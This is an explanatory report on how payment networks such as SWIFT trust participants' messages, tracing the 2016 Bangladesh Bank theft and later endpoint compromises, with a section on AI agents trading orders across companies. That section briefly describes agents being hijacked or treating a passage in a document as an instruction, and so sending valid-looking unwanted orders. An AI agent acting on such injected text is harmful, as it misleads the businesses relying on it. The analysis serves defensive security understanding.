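# Trust Between AI Agents of Different Organizations: Lessons from Payment Network Compromises

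## What does an organization trust when it acts on another's message?

On a federated messaging network, independent organizations, called participants, exchange messages under common rules while each runs its own systems. The best-known example is SWIFT (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication), which banks use to send one another payment instructions. A newer kind is forming among companies that use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf and can send requests to other companies' agents. On both kinds of network, the receiver pays out money or ships goods because a message appears to come from a participant entitled to ask. It usually does, but an intruder who takes over a participant's systems can send messages in that participant's name, as thieves did in 2016 at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. Other participants may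 then act on those messages as if they were genuine.

### How a message between banks moves money

Swift is a cooperative based in Belgium and owned by its users. Its *Who we are* reports more than 12,500 connected institutions and an average of over 53 million messages a day. The 2023 average was 47.6 million, according to *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024) by the National Bank of Belgium, which leads the central banks' oversight of Swift. Each message carries an instruction to the receiving bank, not money, and any money moves in the banks' own books. In its account of the central banks' oversight, Swift describes itself as "neither a payment nor a settlement system".

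Money moves across borders mostly through correspondent banking, in which one bank (the correspondent) holds deposits for other banks (the respondents) and makes payments for them. *Correspondent banking* (2016), a report by the central banks' Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), describes the steps of such a payment. Suppose a furniture maker with an account at bank A owes 50,000 dollars to a timber merchant with an account at bank C, in another country. A and C hold no accounts with each other, but both have one at bank B. Bank A takes 50,000 dollars from the furniture maker's account, makes a matching entry in its own record of its account at B, and sends B a message. B deducts the sum from A's account, adds it to C's, and sends C a message. C updates its own record and credits the timber merchant. If B and C belong to the same payment system, B can pay C through that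 system instead.

Settlement, the point at which one bank has actually paid another, happens here in B's books. B now owes A 50,000 dollars less and owes C 50,000 dollars more. Settlement depends on B debiting A's account, which B does on the basis of a message. B cannot see the furniture maker's account, the timber merchant's invoice or the clerk at bank A who entered the payment.

B is sometimes even further removed, as in what the CPMI calls nested correspondent banking, where several smaller banks have no account with B and reach it through one of B's respondent banks. International rules against money laundering accept that B's knowledge is limited here. B must look into the respondent bank's business and controls, but need not, as a matter of course, do the same for that bank's customers. Some of the banks that the CPMI interviewed believed they had to know their customers' customers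 anyway but were unsure how far this duty went, and this uncertainty was one reason banks were giving up correspondent relationships. These banks were worried about money laundering, but the same limit on B's knowledge applies to forged instructions. Long chains are the exception, at least on SWIFT's own figures, which show that 86% of payments go directly or through a single intermediary.

### The endpoint

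In computing, "endpoint" usually means a device. The *Glossary* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued with its 2025 digital identity guidelines lists laptops, phones and servers among its examples. Central banks use the word more broadly. CPMI's *Reducing the risk of wholesale payments fraud related to endpoint security* (2018) sets out a strategy against fraud in large payments between financial institutions. Sweet (2019), a presentation on that strategy, defines an endpoint as the point in place and time at which two parties exchange a payment instruction. The parties may be a network and a participant, a payment system and a participant, a payment system and a network, or two participants.

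An endpoint in this sense is, in Sweet's words, "each link in the chain", not only the two ends. If both messages in the furniture maker's payment travel over SWIFT, the instruction changes hands four times: from A to SWIFT, from SWIFT to B, from B back to SWIFT, and from SWIFT to C. The security of each point depends on hardware and software, on who can enter the room and who can log in, and on the surrounding organization and procedures. Bank A's endpoint therefore includes the clerk who approves payments as well as the computer the clerk uses.

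In an endpoint compromise, someone gains control of a participant's endpoint and can send messages in that participant's name. The network's operator has limited power to prevent this, because the participant chooses the staff, maintains the computers and hands out the passwords. Erl (2018), in *Strategy for reducing the risk of wholesale payments fraud*, a presentation for the European Central Bank, holds the endpoint ultimately responsible for its own security. The concern predates the 2016 theft. Erl cites a warning in international principles for payment systems from 2001 that a system is only as secure as its weakest link.

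### Four questions about one transfer

Go back to the moment when bank B has received A's message and has not yet touched A's account. B could ask four things:

1. Who sent this message?
2. Did anyone alter it on the way?
3. Was the sender allowed to ask for this payment?
4. Did the principal want it?

Authentication means checking who sent a message and whether it arrived unaltered. Authorization means deciding whether the sender may have the requested action done. The principal is the person or organization someone acts for, in this case the furniture maker.

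Suppose bank A signs its messages digitally. It has two keys, which are long, mathematically related numbers. A keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who needs to check its messages. A's software computes a signature from the text of the message and the private key. Bank B's software tests the signature against the text and the public key, and the test succeeds only if A's private key produced that signature for exactly that text. If someone changes 50,000 to 80,000 on the way, the test fails. According to NIST, digital signatures protect authenticity and integrity and make it harder for a signer to disown a message later. They do not keep the message secret or stop anyone from resending a valid one. A network needs other means to prevent repeats, such as a serial number on each message.

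So B knows that the text is intact and that someone used A's private key, but not who used it. Under NIST's definition of authentication, a claimant proves "possession and control" of something, such as a key or a password, that belongs to a particular account. That is good evidence about the claimant as long as nobody else controls the key. An intruder who controls the computer on which bank A signs its payments can produce a false instruction with a valid signature. Stronger cryptography would not help B, because the message was already false when A's system signed it.

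NIST lists one countermeasure against this kind of malicious software, which is to require the user to do something deliberate, such as pressing a button, before a login succeeds. This makes it harder for the software to misuse the login without the user noticing. However, pressing the button confirms only that a person meant to log in. It doesn't confirm that the furniture maker meant to pay the timber merchant.

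B can judge only from outside whether the sender was allowed to request the payment. It can check that the account belongs to A, that the balance covers the payment and that the amount is within any agreed limit. A false message from A's own systems can pass all these checks. Bank A keeps the list of employees who may approve a payment, and up to what amount, inside the bank, where B cannot consult it and the intruder may have changed it.

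The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) was in B's position in 2016, when it received the false instructions from Bangladesh Bank. The New York Fed's *Statement on Media Reports About Bangladesh* (2016) called them "fully authenticated". This was accurate, because the intruders had taken over Bangladesh Bank's systems and not SWIFT's platform, according to a later summary by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals. The Fed also takes further steps before it acts on an authenticated instruction. According to a Fed letter quoted in The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, these steps serve to keep dollars from reaching people and places under sanctions and, unlike SWIFT's authentication, are "not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorised transfer". The Fed was thus relying on a check of the sender to stop unauthorized transfers, which such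 a check cannot do once the wrong person controls the sender's systems.

B still doesn't know whether the furniture maker wants the payment made. The furniture maker has no account with B, so B would have to ask through bank A. If it asks over the connection that brought the instruction, the intruder may reply. Out-of-band confirmation avoids this by using a separate channel, such as a call to a telephone number that B already had on file. But it takes time and staff, so at 600 messages a second banks can confirm only a small share of payments this way, and it is hard to choose which ones.

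### AI agents, tokens and delegation

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It takes a goal in ordinary language and works towards it in steps by reading documents, operating other software and sending messages. Protocols such as Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, give the agents of different companies a common format for their requests.

Suppose a pump maker's purchasing manager tells the company's agent to order replacement bearings from a regular supplier. The agent sends the order to the supplier's agent, which can accept it and have the warehouse ship the parts. The pump maker is the principal, and the manager speaks for it. The supplier is the verifier, the organization that, like bank B, receives a request and must decide whether to act on it.

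If the order is signed, the supplier learns, as B did, that the text is intact and that someone or something used the pump maker's key. The signature is less closely tied to a person than one at a bank, because an agent can sign orders all day without any employee seeing them.

For authorization, the supplier will probably rely on an access token, a piece of data that entitles its holder to do certain things for a certain time. The supplier's login service might issue the pump maker's agent a token for placing orders until the end of the month. The agent attaches the token to each order, and the supplier's software checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers ordering. A bearer token works for anyone who presents it, but other tokens work only with a particular key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Requiring a key helps against theft in transit, but much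 less against an intruder inside the pump maker's systems, who may be able to use the token and the key together.

The token shows the supplier that someone authorized this agent to place orders, which a signature does not show. But that person authorized orders in general, in advance, so the supplier can't use the token to distinguish an order for the bearings the manager wanted from an order for a truckload that nobody wanted.

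Delegated authority is permission that a principal gives to an agent, and the agent may pass part of it on. If the pump maker's agent leaves the transport to a freight company's agent, the freight agent might then ask the supplier to send the crate to a different warehouse. Any authority for this request has passed from the pump maker to its own agent and then to the freight company's agent, a sequence called a delegation chain. The supplier can authenticate the freight agent with certainty and still not know whether the pump maker ever let the freight company redirect its goods. A correspondent bank is in a similar position with its respondent banks' customers, because it has vetted the respondents but relies on their word about the customers.

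The supplier is worse off than the bank in one respect. Apart from honest mistakes, a false payment instruction requires an intruder or a dishonest employee. An agent can send an unwanted order even when only authorized people control every key, token and computer, if the model misunderstands the manager or treats a passage in a document as an instruction. This order looks the same to the supplier as a genuine order or one from a hijacked agent.

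### Why one participant's break-in concerns the others

Sweet grants that every participant in a payment network has a strong incentive to prevent fraud, but part of the harm falls on others. After a break-in at one bank, the rest may lose confidence in legitimate messages and hold back payments to protect themselves. That leaves other banks short of money they were expecting, and enough unsettled payments could eventually disturb the whole financial system. Sweet presents this as a risk, not as something that had happened, and it is why Sweet thinks neither the network's operator nor any single participant can solve the problem alone.

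Among trading companies, the damage would spread differently. An intruder who controlled the pump maker's agent could place orders with every supplier that accepts its token, and each supplier would find its own order valid even after checking it carefully. The freight company poses a harder problem because it carries goods for many customers. Whoever controls its agent can make requests in the name of all of them, including customers whose own systems haven't been compromised. Those customers might learn of it only when a delivery failed to arrive.

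## What happened at Bangladesh Bank in 2016?

Bangladesh Bank keeps most of its international reserves in a dollar account at the New York Fed. On Thursday, February 4, 2016, thieves used the bank's own SWIFT connection to send the New York Fed 35 instructions to pay out $951 million from that account. The Fed stopped 30 of them, worth $850 million, and carried out the other five, worth $101 million. A bank in Sri Lanka sent back $20 million. The remaining $81 million reached four accounts in the Philippines, and most of it disappeared into casinos.

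This was an endpoint compromise. Before the first instruction went out, intruders had gained control of the computers Bangladesh Bank used to send and receive SWIFT messages. US prosecutors attribute the theft to a hacking team that worked for the North Korean government, and in 2018 they charged one alleged member, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. Bangladesh's own criminal case is unfinished, and in November 2026 the filing of the report was postponed for the hundredth time, according to the news service bdnews24.com (2026).

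The most detailed timeline is one party's account, Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), which opened a lawsuit in New York against a Philippine bank and others. The judge, Schofield (2020), restated its main facts in *Opinion & Order*, but only by assuming, as is usual at that stage, that the plaintiff's allegations were true.

### The orders reach New York

The first order arrived at the New York Fed at about 9:55 a.m. (8:55 p.m. in Dhaka), after Bangladesh Bank had closed for the weekend. According to the complaint, 36 orders arrived in the first hour and a half. The Fed rejected 35 of them because they did not name an intermediary bank. Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that later received the $81 million, had no account at the New York Fed, so the money had to pass through a US bank where RCBC had one.

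The thieves added the missing names and sent 34 of the orders again between about 12:30 and 2 p.m. The published totals differ because Schofield's figure of 70 orders includes both batches, while the usual figure of 35 matches the 34 corrected orders plus the one that was complete from the start. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) gives a slightly different account, in which officials of both banks say that 35 orders were rejected and all 35 were corrected and sent again.

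According to the complaint, the four payments to the Philippines left the account between 12:26 and 1:02 p.m. They were for roughly $6 million, $30 million, $20 million and $25 million. The fifth payment, of $20 million, went to Sri Lanka.

SWIFT could see only valid messages from Bangladesh Bank's own system. In a 2018 criminal complaint, the US Department of Justice described them as authenticated messages that were "not actually authorized by the victim bank". According to Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, a SWIFT manager who later looked at the logs wrote to the bank's governor that someone had compromised a user account at the bank.

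The New York Fed could see more than SWIFT because it held the account and had its payment history. A source close to Bangladesh Bank told Das and Spicer that the bank had sent the Fed 285 payment instructions in the eight months to January 2016, fewer than two per working day, and that none of them paid an individual. Then 35 arrived within about four hours. Most were for individuals, and nearly all had been rejected once, corrected and resubmitted. But the five that the Fed paid had the right format and valid SWIFT authentication, and the Fed's systems executed them automatically.

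The intermediary banks for the Philippine payments were Wells Fargo, Bank of New York Mellon and Citibank. Each received one or two transfers for an RCBC customer over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. They could not see the rejected orders or the 30 that the Fed was holding. The payments came to them from the New York Fed, whose own systems had not been compromised, so they had even less reason for doubt than the Fed did.

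The receiving banks could see the names on the accounts. The order to Sri Lanka named the recipient as "Shalika Fundation". Staff at Pan Asia Banking Corporation noticed the misspelling and the unusual size of the payment, held the money and later returned it. RCBC received four very large sums for accounts that had been idle for almost nine months.

### Why the Fed paid five orders and stopped thirty

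The New York Fed explained its procedure in a letter to US Representative Carolyn Maloney, which The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role* quotes at length. After SWIFT has authenticated an instruction, the Fed's software checks whether the payment might breach US sanctions and whether the format is correct. If an instruction fails either check, an employee looks at it. The vast majority pass, and no employee sees them. Neither check compares an instruction with the customer's usual activity.

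On the afternoon of February 4, after clearing some earlier payments, the Fed's screening software flagged several orders in a batch of 30 for sanctions review. The employee who examined them saw that similar orders had been flagged close together, and the Fed decided to hold them and ask Bangladesh Bank what they were for. In the Fed's account, the sanctions check led its staff to the fraud, although the check was not designed to find it.

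According to Das and Spicer's sources, the word "Jupiter" in the RCBC branch's address set off the alarm. Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran, neither of which had anything to do with the theft. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case called it a "total fluke" that the Fed had not paid out the whole $951 million.

The coincidence does not fully explain the outcome, because Das and Spicer also report that the word appeared in the four Philippine orders that the Fed had already paid. If the software was screening for the word, it should have stopped those orders too. The dates are also hard to reconcile. According to the Fed's letter, the sanctions flags came on Thursday afternoon, but sources in both countries told Das and Spicer that the name raised the alarm during a fuller review on Friday.

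Bangladesh Bank said instead, in an internal document of March 13, 2016, that the Fed blocked the 30 orders because they lacked details about the recipients, according to Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery*. The bank may have confused this with the morning's rejections, when the orders lacked the names of intermediary banks. But the Fed may also have had a separate objection, since its first query to Dhaka mentioned "varying details" in the payments.

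Accounts also differ on what the Fed did before paying. Inquirer's *New York Fed questioned after hack on Bangladesh account* reports that Maloney asked why the Fed had requested reconfirmation of all 35 orders and then executed five without waiting for a reply. The Fed disputed this. It said that it asked central banks about an instruction only if the instruction had a fatal formatting error or a manual review gave it a reason to ask. According to the Fed, it asked on February 4 about orders it had not yet executed, and only on February 5 about payments it had already made.

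None of these reports identifies anything in the five orders themselves that would explain why they were treated differently. A source close to Bangladesh Bank told Reuters that the names on the four paid Philippine orders also appeared on some of the blocked ones. According to the complaint, about $170 million in orders named a fifth account at RCBC, opened on the same day as the others, and the Fed paid none of them. The most likely explanation is that the five orders cleared the automatic checks before anyone looked at the orders as a group.

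### Why nobody in Dhaka answered

The Fed sent its first query late on Thursday afternoon in New York, when it was nearly 4 a.m. in Dhaka on Friday, the first day of the weekend there. The Fed asked about 12 of the orders and noted that they named individuals as beneficiaries. The bank in Manila then closed for a long weekend because Monday was a holiday for the Chinese New Year.

| | Thu, Feb 4 | Fri, Feb 5 | Sat, Feb 6 | Sun, Feb 7 | Mon, Feb 8 | Tue, Feb 9 |
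|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaka | open | weekend | weekend | open | open | open |
| New York | open | open | weekend | weekend | open | open |
| Manila | open | open | weekend | weekend | holiday | open |

After Thursday, the next working day in all three cities was Tuesday. Bangladesh Bank and the New York Fed were next both open on Monday, but their office hours barely overlapped because of the 11-hour time difference.

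A few staff came in on both days of the weekend, so the weekend would have mattered less if Bangladesh Bank's records had been intact. Jubair Bin-Huda, a joint director, arrived at about 10:30 on Friday morning and went to collect the SWIFT messages that a printer normally produced automatically. There were none, and he could not print them manually. The printer had failed before, so Huda assumed this was another fault, asked colleagues to deal with it and left. His colleagues went home at about 12:30 without fixing it.

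The intruders had disabled the printer and had probably also changed the bank's electronic records. According to Reuters' *These Cyber Thieves Hacked the Heart of the Global Financial System* (2016), researchers at the defence company BAE Systems concluded that a program could delete records of the false orders and their confirmations from the bank's database. BAE had not examined the bank's computers directly, and Bangladeshi police said at the time that they had not found the program. Either way, staff who checked the local records on Friday could not have learned which payments the bank had apparently ordered in New York.

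The Fed's other means of alerting its customer also relied on SWIFT messages to the endpoint that the intruders controlled. For every payment it makes for a central bank, the Fed immediately sends a notice that it has carried out the instruction, and its letter says that the account holder is responsible for reading these notices. On Friday it sent two more queries, one about four of the five completed payments and one about the 30 orders on hold. Das and Spicer found no attempt by the Fed to reach Dhaka outside SWIFT. A former employee told them that clients such as Bangladesh often took up to three days to answer SWIFT messages, so a day without a reply was unlikely to worry anyone in New York.

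On Saturday Huda found that the SWIFT software would not start. At about 12:30 p.m., nearly 40 hours after the first order, the staff managed to print the messages and saw the false orders and the Fed's questions for the first time. They did not tell the bank's governor until Sunday.

Now Bangladesh Bank could not reach the Fed. Its staff contacted SWIFT, which advised them to "cordon off" the local server while they assessed the damage. Because SWIFT messaging was down, they searched the Fed's website for contact details and sent several emails, one of which read: "Our system has been hacked. Please stop all payment (debit) instructions immediately." They also telephoned and sent a fax. Nobody answered, because the Fed monitored the email address only on weekdays, and the phone and fax numbers were also for weekday use.

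On Monday, with its SWIFT connection working again, Bangladesh Bank told the Fed that all 35 orders were false. The message arrived at about 1 a.m. in New York, about six hours before the relevant staff came to work. That evening the Fed told Bangladesh Bank that it had alerted the intermediary banks. Bangladesh Bank had also written to those banks itself. According to its internal document, Wells Fargo replied the same day, Bank of New York Mellon replied a day later that it could not find the transaction, and Citigroup did not answer four messages.

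### Most of the money was still in Manila on Tuesday

By then the money had long since left the United States. Fedwire transfers are often final as soon as they are sent, so the Fed could not take the payments back without help from banks further along the payment chain.

Someone had opened the four accounts at RCBC in May 2015 under invented names, each with a deposit of $500. According to the complaint, $22.7 million left one of them on Friday afternoon, the day the money arrived. That evening an employee in RCBC's settlements department noticed the large transfers into accounts with no previous activity and reported them. The bank put a hold on the accounts, but about 45 minutes later a senior manager had it lifted. The branch had assured RCBC's head office that the account holders were wealthy, long-standing clients who had been expecting the transfers.

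RCBC was best placed to notice the problem because it could see both the sums and the accounts, and one of its employees did recognize the pattern. But she could not see that Bangladesh Bank had never ordered the payments, and the only people who could have told her were in Dhaka and did not yet know.

Bangladesh Bank's requests to stop the payments reached RCBC's SWIFT system on Monday evening, but nobody read them until 9:11 on Tuesday morning because RCBC had been logged off since Sunday. The complaint alleges that someone logged it off to keep the requests out and cites the timing as evidence, though the bank was also closed on Sunday and Monday. The closure less easily explains why staff moved about $58.2 million from the four accounts to other accounts at RCBC between 10:24 and 11:37 on Tuesday. The original four held a total of $68,335.63 when the bank froze them at 3:31 p.m. RCBC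 then told Bangladesh Bank that it had placed "the remaining proceeds" on hold, without saying how little remained.

When RCBC opened on Tuesday, over four days after the Fed paid, more than 70% of the money was still in the accounts that first received it. A freeze at any time over the long weekend would have saved that money. In July 2017, $65.75 million was still missing, according to *BB, NY Fed, SWIFT commit to recover rest of heist money* (Islam, 2017).

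### The charge of a "major lapse"

In its March 13 document, Bangladesh Bank said the New York Fed had committed "a major lapse" by paying five orders that it later marked for review. The bank was also looking for grounds to sue. The New York Fed declined to comment on the document and referred to its statement that the instructions were "fully authenticated". Richard Dzina, a New York Fed executive, later said that staff had "acted properly" in releasing the money because the thieves held valid credentials (Reuters, 2016).

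The Fed held that its customers and SWIFT were primarily responsible for preventing unauthorized transfers. SWIFT said in a statement carried by CTMfile that Bangladesh Bank was "responsible for the security of its own systems". Bangladesh Bank, whose systems had failed, thought the Fed should have noticed that the orders were odd. Each party had a point, but under this division of responsibility no one outside Dhaka was responsible for asking whether Bangladesh Bank really wanted the payments.

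The Fed's reply describes its procedures accurately. The Fed followed its rules, which did not require it to compare an order with the customer's past behaviour. The reply is weaker as a defence of those procedures, because the Fed already had the account's history and could have seen a sudden run of payments to individuals without Bangladesh Bank's help. Credit card companies look for such patterns while a payment is under way, but the Fed usually reviewed payments a day later, two former employees told Das and Spicer.

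Spicer and Finkle (2016) report in *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks* that, before the heist, senior Fed security officials had considered the risk that criminals might take over computers at a foreign central bank and reach its account in New York, but had judged it unlikely.

Bangladesh Bank's lawyer, Ajmalul Hossain, also criticized the Fed for not asking the recipients' banks to hold the money once it doubted payments it had already made. The Fed's letter answered only Maloney's questions and does not address this. The dates support Hossain. By Friday the Fed was asking about four completed payments, yet it told Bangladesh Bank only on Monday evening that it had alerted the intermediary banks. An earlier warning could not have saved the $22.7 million that left the first account on Friday afternoon in Manila, when it was still night in New York. It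 might have saved much of the rest if RCBC had acted on it, but RCBC had already lifted one hold and was slow to impose another.

### Confirmation by telephone

The two banks changed their arrangements within days. According to Bangladesh Bank's internal document, the Fed insisted on a new security protocol, which took effect on February 15 and added several layers of authentication. Reuters' *NY Fed and Bangladesh’s Central Bank Are Scaling Back Cybersecurity Measures* (2016) describes what appears to be the same arrangement but credits it to Bangladesh Bank. Fed staff had to telephone one of two or three named officials before acting on a SWIFT instruction from Dhaka, and they could compare the official's voice with a sample on file. A source told Das and Spicer that the Fed also set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders, so that a bank in trouble would no longer have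 to search a website for a number.

The telephone calls are a form of out-of-band confirmation, which the Fed lacked on February 4. Even if called at midnight, an honest official would have denied authorizing a $30 million payment to a stranger.

The banks soon reconsidered the arrangement. On August 16, 2016, the Fed, Bangladesh Bank and SWIFT met in New York to discuss, in the words of Swift's *New York Meeting* (2016), putting the account "on a path to more normalized long-term operations". Two sources told Reuters that the banks had agreed to drop the extra checks and return to SWIFT alone, but had not yet settled the timetable. SWIFT had by then promised its users new security tools. A senior official in Dhaka thought Bangladesh Bank needed more time to improve its own system first.

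Both sources said that the Fed wanted to drop the calls because they delayed genuine payments. The time difference is a more likely cause of the delays than the number of calls, which would have been small if Bangladesh Bank was still sending fewer than two instructions per working day. When the Fed's staff start work at 9 a.m., it is 8 p.m. in Dhaka, and on Fridays the officials they need to call are off duty.

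## Did the same failure recur on other payment networks?

The same failure recurred on both SWIFT and domestic networks, before and after the theft from Bangladesh Bank. According to *Swift user break-ins a ‘repeat business’ for hackers*, an article on the news site Risk.net, at least eight times in three years thieves took over the payment system of a small bank in an emerging country and sent false transfers through banks in richer countries. Similar thefts hit payment systems in Mexico in 2018 and Brazil in 2025. At a large Indian bank, employees sent the false messages themselves.

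### Break-ins at single banks

Thieves robbed Banco del Austro, a commercial bank in Ecuador, in this way a year before the Bangladesh Bank theft. Between January 12 and 22, 2015, they used an employee's SWIFT login to send at least 12 transfer requests to Wells Fargo, the bank's correspondent in San Francisco. Wells Fargo paid $12 million to accounts in Hong Kong, Dubai and the United States, according to SecurityWeek. The details became public only because Banco del Austro sued Wells Fargo. Reuters' *Cyber Thieves Are Exploiting the Backbone of Global Banking* (2016) draws on the court papers.

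Wells Fargo was in much the same position as the New York Fed would be a year later. It told the court it had not verified the requests because they came through SWIFT, which it called "among the most widely used and secure" systems for transferring money. Banco del Austro answered that the requests arrived outside its normal business hours and for unusually large amounts, both of which Wells Fargo could have seen. But Banco del Austro itself took more than a week to discover that money was missing, even though it knew which payments it had ordered.

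Citibank had paid another $1.8 million on false requests from the same terminal and later repaid all of it. Wells Fargo returned $958,700 of the money it had moved to a Wells Fargo account in Los Angeles. By 2016 Banco del Austro had recovered about $2.8 million of the $13.8 million stolen. Neither Banco del Austro nor Wells Fargo told SWIFT, which first heard of the theft when Reuters asked about it in May 2016. SWIFT therefore could not use the case to warn its other users, including Bangladesh Bank, in the year between the two thefts.

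Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan lost much less. In October 2017 intruders used its SWIFT system to send about $60 million to accounts in Cambodia, Sri Lanka and the United States. The bank discovered malware on its computers early that month. Taiwan's banking bureau, cited by the security company Tripwire, said the bank had recovered $57 million from Cambodia, $1.6 million from Sri Lanka and $1 million from the United States. That leaves a loss of about $400,000, closer to the $500,000 reported in Reuters' *Taiwan's Far Eastern International fined T$8 million over SWIFT hacking incident* (2017) than to the $50,000 in Finextra's *Taiwan's Far Eastern International Bank suffers malware attack* (2017).

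The receiving banks probably still held most of this money when the alarm reached them and, unlike RCBC in 2016, froze it in time.

### One provider, many banks

Many banks hire an outside company to connect them to a payment network. The company's systems then become part of the bank's endpoint, although the bank does not run them and may know little about who can use them.

Tien Phong Bank in Vietnam had such an arrangement. According to SecurityWeek, the bank noticed a suspicious SWIFT transfer of more than €1 million in the last quarter of 2015 and lost nothing because it immediately contacted everyone involved. It later said that hackers might have attacked the outside vendor it used to connect to SWIFT, and that it had stopped using that vendor, as Reuters reported in *Vietnam Bank Says It Thwarted SWIFT Messaging Fraud Attempt* (2016). The bank did not name the vendor, so it is hard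 to tell whether other banks were at risk.

In Mexico, thieves struck five institutions in three weeks in 2018. All five belonged to SPEI, the system through which the central bank, Banco de México, passes transfers between Mexican banks. On April 17, one participant found that its systems had issued transfer orders it had not authorized. The same happened to two more participants on April 24, another on April 26 and the last on May 8. These dates come from a summary of a central bank report by the news site Portal Automotriz. SPEI's central system was intact, and the money came from the institutions' funds, not their clients' accounts.

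The stolen money went to 836 accounts at ten banks. The central bank put the total at 300 million pesos ($15.2 million), according to Central Banking's *Bank of Mexico admits $15.2 million went missing in cyber heist*. That is an average of about $18,000 per account. The central bank's governor said, in remarks carried by Portal Político, that no transfer exceeded 600,000 pesos and that within minutes people were withdrawing 200,000 to 300,000 pesos at a time in cash. A bank has much less reason to question $18,000 arriving in an idle account than $30 million. Some receiving banks still found the transfers suspicious and alerted the senders.

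All five victims connected to SPEI with third-party software. They may have shared a single weakness, but the central bank left open whether the fault was in the software or in the banks' own systems that ran it. The attacks took place on four different days, which suggests that the thieves had to get into each bank separately. Even so, the central bank judged 43 other participants to be at high risk and made them switch to a backup connection.

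The clearest examples come from Brazil, where the provider itself sent the messages. Some financial firms have no direct link to the central bank's network, which includes Pix, the country's instant payment system, and connect through C&M Software instead. On June 30, 2025, thieves used C&M's systems to take money from reserve accounts, which financial institutions keep at the central bank to pay one another. *Cyber breach hits Brazil payment firm* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reports that BMP, a financial company, said it and five other institutions were victims. A C&M director said the attackers had fraudulently used clients' credentials. Receivers would have seen payments that appeared to come from those clients.

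According to a timeline from LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, the first false payments left BMP's reserve account at 2 a.m. BMP learned of the theft at 4 a.m., when an executive at another bank told it that a Pix transfer of $3.3 million had just arrived. BMP contacted C&M at 5 a.m. But two cryptocurrency platforms had already noticed abnormal purchases at 12:18 a.m., so either the thieves had begun with another institution's money or one of the times is wrong.

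The total stolen remains unsettled, and estimates collected by LACNIC (2025, in Portuguese) range from 400 million to 3 billion reais. A preliminary central bank estimate, reported by the news site Brazil Journal, was 800 million reais (roughly $145 million) from eight institutions. Early reports put BMP's loss at 400 million reais, but BMP told the police it was 541 million. BMP had recovered 160 million by July 3.

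Two months later, attackers targeted Sinqia, another company that connects institutions to Pix. On August 29, Sinqia detected unauthorized payments between businesses and stopped processing transactions the same day. Its parent company, Evertec, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the payments totaled about 710 million reais ($130 million) and affected two client institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Brazilian Fintech Giant Sinqia Reveals $130m Heist Attempt*. The attackers had used an IT vendor's stolen credentials, as SC Media reported in *Theft of $130M attempted on Brazilian fintech firm heist*, so the weak point was two companies away from the institutions whose money was at stake.

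One of those institutions was HSBC's Brazilian arm, so the danger extends beyond small firms that cannot afford their own connection. According to the newspaper O Globo, cited in teiss' *Hackers target Brazil’s Pix system in $77 million attempted theft*, the thieves tried to steal about 380 million reais from HSBC and 40 million from a smaller firm, Artta, and the central bank stopped about 350 million. The attempted thefts total about 420 million, well below Evertec's later figure, so subtracting the 350 million from either total would not give a reliable loss.

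The Sinqia attack only partly fits the idea that one compromise reaches every client, since the false payments affected just two of them. But the central bank then cut Sinqia off from the national payment infrastructure until it had repaired its systems, according to CyberInsider, so every client that relied on it for Pix lost that connection. The central bank issued new requirements for providers like Sinqia a week after the attack. C&M is now in what the central bank calls an "orderly wind-down", according to BTW Media.

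### When the sender is an employee

Punjab National Bank (PNB), one of India's largest state banks, was defrauded without an outsider having to break in. The fraud involved letters of undertaking, which are guarantees that let a bank's customer borrow for a short time from another bank's foreign branch. If the customer does not repay, the issuing bank must. PNB alleged that two junior officials at a Mumbai branch had issued unauthorized letters over SWIFT for companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi and his uncle, Mehul Choksi, according to *PNB Adopts Strict SWIFT Controls After Nirav Modi Fraud Case*, a Reuters report in The Quint.

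The foreign branches of other Indian banks received guarantees from PNB's own SWIFT system and lent money based on them. According to the ICC (International Chamber of Commerce), police alleged that staff had not entered the guarantees in PNB's main accounting software, which hid them from the rest of the bank. To find the liabilities, someone would have had to compare PNB's accounts with its outgoing SWIFT messages.

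The practice went on for almost seven years, from the first letters in March 2011 until the fraud became public in February 2018. In an answer to Parliament, India's Ministry of Finance (2018) put the fraudulent guarantees at 129.7 billion rupees, or about $2 billion. That is more than the highest estimates for all the other cases here combined, although it counts guarantees rather than money taken directly from accounts. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, attributed the fraud to "delinquent behaviour by one or more employees" and a failure of internal controls in *RBI's statement on fraud in Punjab National Bank* (2018).

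The fraud apparently surfaced when PNB asked diamond companies for a routine cash deposit covering the full value of new letters, and the companies objected that it had never required this before. PNB then looked into the earlier letters, according to a short account published by O'Reilly.

A message from a dishonest employee looked the same to the receiving banks as one from an intruder using that employee's login, but the two problems need different remedies. Telephone confirmation, which the New York Fed introduced after the 2016 theft, works only if the official who answers is honest. A foreign branch that called the Mumbai office to ask about a letter might have reached one of the people who had issued it. The call would have helped only if it went to someone outside the Mumbai office who could check what that office had sent. Even that might not have been enough, since the ICC also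 reports that senior PNB officials misled the central bank in late 2016 about how the bank handled SWIFT.

The theft through C&M involved an insider at a provider shared by several institutions. According to a second LACNIC article, a C&M employee gave the attackers remote access to the company's systems. C&M describes the attack as social engineering (manipulating a person into helping) and the misuse of valid credentials. Through this one employee, the attackers could reach the reserve accounts of at least six institutions, none of which had hired the employee.

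### Who noticed, and how quickly

| Case | Endpoint misused | What the receiver saw | What exposed or stopped it | Sums taken and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banco del Austro, Ecuador, January 2015 (SWIFT) | The bank's, through an employee's login | Valid requests, unusually large and outside business hours | The bank missed the money after more than a week | $13.8 million taken, about $2.8 million returned |
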